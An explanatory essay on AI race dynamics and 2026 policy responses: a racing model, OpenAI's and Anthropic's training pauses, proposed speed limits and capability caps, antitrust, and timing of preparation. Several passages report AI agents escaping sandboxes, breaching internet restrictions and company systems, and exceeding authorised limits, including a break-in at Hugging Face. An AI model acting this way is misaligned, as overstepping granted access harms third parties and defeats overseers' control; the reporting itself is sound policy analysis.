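Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the losing teams were.

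A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, 1.5 and 1.2, and let *e* be 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9. To beat that, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, so it could expect a payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. It has no reason to cut corners, and the leader wins with a 40% risk of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would undercut it. In general, with a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is

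s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If the same two teams had an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the risk would rise to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when teams know less. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
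|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because a team that cuts its precautions pays for it only if it would have won anyway. Among five equal teams that happens a fifth of the time, against half the time with two, so recklessness costs each team less. More teams also tend to mean a smaller gap between the best two. (There is an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win.)

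The danger rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind can't take many precautions without endangering its lead.

The model has a single finish line and no penalty for carelessness before a team reaches it. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected that a system may need some safety to work at all, which would give every team a reason to take precautions. Teams in the model also have no way to prove to each other that they are being careful, although knowing this would help most in an assurance game.

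### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off computer system it was running in, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In its own account, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had stopped one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had then talked to his staff about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, though they might find it hard to agree on one. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, since it may be able to use some of the chips idled by the pause to serve paying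 customers.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause followed several security failures. *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, from the Turkish outlet Webtekno, reports that one agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and that government websites had been accessed without authorisation. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

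It's hard to tell how much all this slowed OpenAI down. At the end of November, Webtekno couldn't confirm whether the September pause was still in force. By then, OpenAI had published a chart of its training progress that included GPT-6.2 and an even better internal model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The public didn't get GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the research behind its successors may have been delayed only slightly.

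### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had its own accidents. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes how Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed environment during a security test and got into the systems of three real companies. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

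On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety work didn't progress well enough. He said no security incident had prompted this. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

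Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, by his account, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic risked nearly half of any lead it had over its closest American rival. It also risked between 12% and 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over the best Chinese developer.

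The effect on everyone else is much smaller, and could be nothing if a rival releases an equally good model first. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tried to model the result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

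METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks of the year, it would still make about as much progress that year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace.

Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues. If that work keeps someone from stealing a model's weights, it will have mattered far more than a delay of a few days. But outsiders don't know how serious those issues were.

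Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

### What their rivals did

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. There is no sign that Google slowed down when its rivals paused, but the releases don't prove that it took advantage of the pauses, since it must have started work on these models earlier.

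Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk didn't commit xAI to any particular policy, and the company had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. In China, Xiaomi published a new family of open-weight models in September, according to SiliconANGLE.

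The companies that paused did so without any assurance that the rest would follow, which a simple prisoner's dilemma wouldn't predict. But their own accidents had given them reasons to stop that were unrelated to rivals, and the pauses were short enough that they stayed among the leaders.

The pauses also did no obvious commercial damage. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, up from more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. Those figures are uncertain, and they are weak evidence of how pausing affected revenue, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. Revenue lost because of a late model would show up months later.

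OpenAI has no listed shares, but Anthropic's rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported. They had begun trading on 19 November after an offering at $83, and fell below that price the following week. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. Investors could also have learned of the delay from Anthropic's prospectus a month earlier.

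### The case against trusting a pause

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause happened. Only the company knew the original date, will see training begin, and decides when its safety work is good enough. The October prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and five weeks later Amodei presented it as responsible leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its products on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

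The same doubt applies to a smaller promise from Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company decides which research counts, and nobody has said that an outsider will check.

A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Evaluators inside the company could also confirm when a run starts and which jobs use a new model. Such access is possible, since METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic this autumn, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

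The second complaint is that rules help the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that frontier labs with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also thought Amodei had worried a lot about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei wants the law to cover only developers at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't affect most start-ups. A company that can spend billions training a frontier model could probably afford auditors too. The burden would be heaviest for a challenger that had just caught up and had little revenue, the kind of company Le Pogam has in mind.

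The best evidence for the sceptics is a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would revise the language on state laws, and Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can add to. What he supports when Congress writes a bill will be better evidence of his position than the leaked draft or his current statements.

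### A legal speed limit

Amodei doesn't ask anyone to rely on voluntary pauses. He proposes five principles for an American law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators check each company's safety practices from the inside.
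4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle, a wait before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, is the most novel. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without it, a company could use each new model immediately to develop the next, which would then arrive sooner. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps design its successor, and an agency could make the wait much longer.

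Suppose full automation of AI research is *k* generations of models away, and each generation has to wait *W* days before it can help. If no work could proceed in the meantime, the total delay would be

kW

If each of three model generations had to wait 75 days, the waits would total about seven months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only large jumps, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the automation of AI research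 by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four.

By these estimates, the wait would delay the frontier by less than a year unless the agency lengthened it. That delay might be tolerable. If the same rule applied to all American developers, the lead that matters would be the one over China, and a five-month delay wouldn't use up even a six-month lead.

Lifland thinks this isn't nearly enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and the United States doesn't have a lead that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. They disagree more about how hard the safety problem is than about how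 races work. An American speed limit could provide a good part of the time needed if a year or two of extra care would solve the problem, but only a deal with China could provide decades.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but worries about enforcement. He expects that a company such as xAI, Meta or Anthropic could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. Officials with the power to block a model, meanwhile, might use it arbitrarily, and critics could say they did so when they forced Anthropic to suspend two models in mid-2026. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions. He has not yet named a sponsor for the speed limit.

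### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on how capable models become, instead of how quickly they improve. On 22 November he suggested measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *pᵢ* at each of *N* places in the text, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

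and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 between 2.5.

Pachocki says OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in mathematics and cybersecurity when models scored below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor AI behaviour much better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

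This has one clear advantage over a cap on compute, which gradually allows more capable models as training methods improve. A model that predicts text better gets a lower score regardless of how it was trained. A METR employee, speaking personally, praised the idea for this reason.

But perplexity misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to use other measurements too. Companies also test their models on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity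 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

It's also unclear where to put the limit. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. So a cautious limit would have to be close to the best score so far, and he hasn't proposed a number.

Publishing scores could make the race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know everyone's capability often take more risks than teams that don't, and Pachocki concedes that his figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. The information would help if companies used it to enforce a common limit, but without one, the leader mainly learns how little room it has to slow down.

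On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

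OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people gave no first limit and named nobody to enforce it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement between labs, while Amodei would leave it to the law. OpenAI complains that a lab that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. That complaint fits an assurance game, in which each lab would slow down if it knew the others would too. If all the labs see it that way, a shared standard and a way to check it might be enough. If even one of them is playing a prisoner's dilemma, it will sign and then cheat unless someone can punish it. Amodei's plan is sturdier because a legal penalty works in both cases, though only against companies the law can reach.

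### Antitrust law

An agreement between rival companies to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering whether it did some good. A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to release better models before a certain date could closely resemble such a deal.

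Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Official encouragement doesn't help much either. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had fixed prices and claimed the government had known and approved. Signing the White House Accord therefore wouldn't necessarily protect companies that agreed to delay their models.

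Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies could likewise agree to delay something expensive that the public needs, such as better safeguards, and present the agreement as coordination.

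AI companies still have several lawful options. Each can slow down on its own and publicly explain why. They can lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. They can also develop common technical standards, which courts tend to judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Anthropic is already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. Pachocki's proposal would begin as such a standard, but a promise to stop at a certain score would be much closer to a limit on output.

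Congress could remove the doubt with an exemption, and it has made similar ones before. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require developers to report their training runs, also lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei's speed limit wouldn't need an exemption, because companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other.

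## Is it better to prepare now or to wait?

Congress could exempt AI companies from antitrust law now, or wait until they have worked out a slowdown that needs an exemption. It may write the wrong exemption if it acts now, but the chance to slow down may have passed if it waits.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same problem for AI policy in general. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may no longer be able to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It also warns of the opposite mistake of acting too early and entrenching measures that don't work. The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, though AI may become entrenched within years, whereas the car took decades.

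### The case for preparing now

People who want to prepare now rely on four premises: there may be little time left, some choices are irreversible, institutions take years to build, and clear evidence may come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the Oxford research group Forethought, defends all four (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

MacAskill and Moorhouse think time may be short because AI could soon do much of the world's research. The total effort of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the effective mental work done by AI grows more than twentyfold. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do today (an invented figure). At those rates, the world's total research effort would grow by about a quarter in the first year and then quadruple in the second, so there might be very little warning. They expect such growth to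 produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Governments wouldn't speed up to match if events moved faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the US government would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

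Some options will also disappear if we wait. If a small group used fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country, nobody could count on better AI to restore the balance later, because the same group would control that too. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power to a one-in-five chance of all of it, so each has a reason to promise now to share, but would lose that reason once it had won. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to leave, but only until AI can do their jobs.

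The third premise is about projects that can't be hurried. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares them to a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish each storey before they start the next. He also gives three reasons to do certain work early. It helps to correct a wrong course before going far along it, training pays off for longer if it comes sooner, and a movement that recruits people who recruit others can grow exponentially. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. By 2026 it had more than 10,000 members.

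Finally, the evidence may arrive too late to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for it to waiting to buy home insurance until there is smoke under the kitchen door. They admit that AI progress could stall, but think much of the preparation would waste few resources if it did.

Comparing preparation to insurance is convincing only if the preparation costs little. Training a hundred officials to understand AI costs almost nothing compared with the possible harm, but a ban on large training runs would cost a great deal, even if superintelligence turned out to be fifty years away or harmless.

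### The case for waiting

Ord gives one of the best arguments for waiting in the same essay. He says we are "nearsighted with respect to time". Distant dangers are hard to make out, so people who work on them early often work on the wrong thing. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then learn that another mattered more, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord's rough judgement was that specific research in 2014 was quite plausibly worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work to build up the field might be worth ten times as much.

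Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey of AI experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median for "transformative" AI, a somewhat different milestone, is now 2038. The date has hardly moved, but it was 26 years away then and is 12 years away now. By his reasoning, specific work is now much more valuable than it was.

Laws can also be nearsighted, and they are harder to abandon than a research project. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the speed limits until 1896, when they also applied to the first light cars. Limits on training compute could similarly outlast the methods that made them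 sensible.

Early rules may also protect companies that are already large. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied what happened when Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to keep the biggest ones, such as Google. Concentration in that market rose by 17%. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

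Delay also harms people. If AI would have helped researchers find a cure for a common disease, people will die because the cure came late, and nobody will know which rule was responsible. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend a larger share of their income on safety, so some of the wealth from AI could pay for precautions. They also suggest that speeding up research on AI methods now might make a later intelligence explosion less abrupt, because fewer improvements would be left to find at once. This is risky, since it would also bring the danger sooner.

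Some problems might also be better left for more capable AI to solve. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as those of nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they think it fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, or when officials can't or won't use the AI's advice. For example, civil servants in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain can't easily use the best models already available to the public.

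### Forecasts that differ by decades

Anyone who wants to wait has to guess how long they can safely do so. Ord collected forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). The table adds the July 2026 figure from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public.

| Forecaster | What they expect | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (2025) | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
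| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | AI that learns any office job on the job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Metaculus | The first "general AI system", judged by a set of tests | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over if its goals were wrong | 2038 |
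| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

These people disagree partly because they aren't all predicting the same thing. Erdil gives the latest date of the group, yet he co-founded Mechanize to speed up automation, so a long timeline doesn't have to mean indifference to AI.

Each forecaster is also very unsure. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that AI reaches his milestone by the end of 2028, the year he considers most likely, and a 10% chance that it does so after 2050. Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. By Kokotajlo's numbers, the milestone has a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. A plan that works only if the milestone arrives in one particular term would therefore probably fail.

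Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can move in either direction as evidence comes in. Over about five years, the average Metaculus forecast went from roughly 50 years away to about five. But then, between February 2025 and July 2026, its median date for the first general AI system moved later, from mid-2030 to October 2032. So 17 months of waiting did little to settle when to expect general AI, even though AI improved a lot in that time.

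Ord thinks government ministers often draw the wrong conclusion from this uncertainty. They pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year because experts agree that it may not. Or they wait for the uncertainty to clear, which Ord expects won't happen until the events arrive. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, and still objected to using "we don't know" as a reason to carry on as usual.

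Ord also relays an argument from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that preparing for early dates deserves more effort than their probability alone would suggest. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so one more person adds more than they would if it came late, when thousands may have worked on it. Ord suspects, though, that some people in AI safety already give early dates too much weight.

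### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All the forecasts in the table predate the most direct measurement so far of how fast a leading company is moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff looked at internal surveys, compute spending, records of training efficiency and test scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other evidence, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

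METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mainly to assist human researchers, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It saw no strong sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

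The headline number is uncertain. METR warns that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If the earlier rate was a quarter below normal, for example, the current rate would be only about 1.4 times normal. METR might also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects.

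The public has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate did not change.

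Anthropic employees told METR they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That number came partly from informal Slack polls. In May, METR had said that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people judge such things badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster.

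Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, reached a similar number by another method in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose a share *s* of normal progress comes from better methods and the rest from more compute. If growth in compute stays the same, then to double overall progress, methods have to improve

(1 + s)/s

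times as fast. That is 3 if *s* is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds, close to Cotra's estimate. But finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra widens her range to 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so she raises the result to about 10.

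Her calculation makes the employees' claim more believable but doesn't confirm it, because her answer depends heavily on assuming that compute and researchers matter equally. She also says that a naive extrapolation, in which faster research produces better AI and so still faster research, leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence would take much longer if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

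METR's finding still strengthens the case for preparing now. It also shows that companies already hold some of the missing evidence, which a government that waits won't necessarily see.

### The point at which waiting stops paying

A small example shows how better knowledge can be worth less than the power to use it. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a rule that suits the technology is worth 100 points to society, and a rule that doesn't suit it costs 40. Legislators who act today have an even chance of getting it right, so they can expect

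0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30

In two years they will know more and have an 80% chance:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72

But by then they may be unable to act, because the industry has gained political influence or people have already copied the models. If *r* is the chance that they can still act, waiting is worth 72*r*, which is more than 30 only if *r* is above about 42%.

If legislators lose 20% of their remaining chance to act each year, *r* is 64% after two years and waiting is worth 46 points, so they should wait. If they lose 40% a year, waiting is worth only 26 points, so they should prepare now. The two options are equally good at a loss of about 35% a year.

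If AI development doubled in speed, legislators would lose as much power in one year as they previously lost in two. An annual loss of 20% would become 36%, just past the point at which the advice reverses. A speedup of the size METR measured at Anthropic could therefore be enough to reverse it, if the whole industry sped up as much and political influence shifted just as quickly.

Legislators might also learn more in the same two years if development is faster, which would favour waiting. The example leaves out any harm done while they wait, and counting that harm would favour acting. The rule in the example is also permanent, but a law with an expiry date would let legislators act now and try again when they know more.

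### The year 2000 bug and the pandemic

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether preparation was worthwhile. Many computer programs written before the 1990s stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared that these programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of finding and fixing the affected programs ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

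Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, concluded that much of the money spent on preparing computers for the date was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems. Defenders reply that those countries and businesses often depended less on computers, or benefited from repairs that software companies had made for larger customers. Some missed errors did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

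The sceptics have the stronger case about the most expensive repairs, since many late or unprepared organisations fixed faults as they appeared. But nobody knew beforehand which faults would be easy to fix, and there was no control group of banks that did nothing. Knowing the exact date also gave people preparing for the year 2000 a big advantage over people preparing for advanced AI.

The pandemic showed a different problem, which is that countries rated as better prepared did not always do better. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for an outbreak. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which came 35th. In 2022, an analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between such scores and infection rates, but it did find fewer infections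 in countries where people trusted their government and each other.

A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* compared countries' excess deaths, including those not recorded as COVID-19, and adjusted for the age of the population. It found that countries with higher scores on the index did do better. So the preparation may have helped somewhat, but the ranking was a poor guide to which countries would do well. A government could likewise have an AI safety institute, a strategy and a reporting form, yet still respond badly if people don't believe its warnings.

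Years of research on other coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the genetic material in some of the new vaccines, helped more than a good score. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. None of them had known which virus was coming, but they had prepared methods that would work on many. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend the same approach for AI. They prefer measures that would help with many problems to detailed plans for one.

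### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments change course when a problem gets their attention, someone has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable. These "policy windows" often close quickly, so people who start drafting a proposal after an accident may finish too late. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an obvious candidate to open such a window.

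Some measures that governments and companies took up afterwards were old ideas. The White House Accord's outside audits, for example, had already been in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Embedded evaluators had a precedent in METR's investigation, which McCandlish says Anthropic began arranging earlier in the year, well before the company promised to let evaluators in. The incident channel between the United States and China resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers have used since the 1960s.

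The break-in caused only some of this. Trump and Xi might have discussed AI at their September summit anyway. The clearest response to the break-in is the item on break-ins in the Accord's December milestones.

Governments mostly didn't adopt the stronger proposals. The United States didn't adopt licensing, mandatory testing or a national duty to report incidents. There were plenty of designs for the first two, but political opposition kept them from being adopted. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Having a proposal ready therefore seems to have helped determine which voluntary measures were adopted, but it wasn't enough to get binding ones accepted.

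The European Union was better prepared because it had already passed a law. The Commission could begin enforcing it on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in. Nobody could have drafted and passed such a law in that time, but European lawmakers had taken the risk of acting years earlier.

### Preparation that people can reverse

The example with invented numbers gives a different answer when mistakes do little harm. Suppose the legislators are considering a small research programme that they could cancel without loss, and assume it has the same possible benefit as the rule. Starting now is then worth 50 points, and waiting two years is worth 80*r*. If they lose 30% of their remaining chance to act each year, *r* is 49%. They should start the programme now, because 50 is more than 39, but wait before making the binding rule, because waiting is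 worth 35 points and acting now is worth 30. People who agree about how fast AI is moving can still support one kind of measure and oppose the other.

Much of the proposed preparation is of the cheaper kind. Governments can train officials, pay technical experts better and let civil servants use advanced models securely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, calls on governments to increase transparency and reporting by frontier developers, so that scientists have evidence to work with. Governments can also pay engineers to test ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement, long before deciding whether they want one. This research fits Ord's skyscraper comparison well, because a treaty signed in a hurry can't rely on untested devices.

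Many opponents of binding limits accept at least some preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, support incident reporting and research on risks. Kratsios opposes global governance but didn't object to sharing best practices.

Reversible measures also have drawbacks. Reports can leak trade secrets to rivals, and the staff of a new agency will usually find reasons to keep it going. People who expect superintelligence soon worry that politicians will fund research instead of making decisions. That concern is fair if the next few years are the dangerous ones, because even a well-tested inspection device is useless until someone agrees to inspections.

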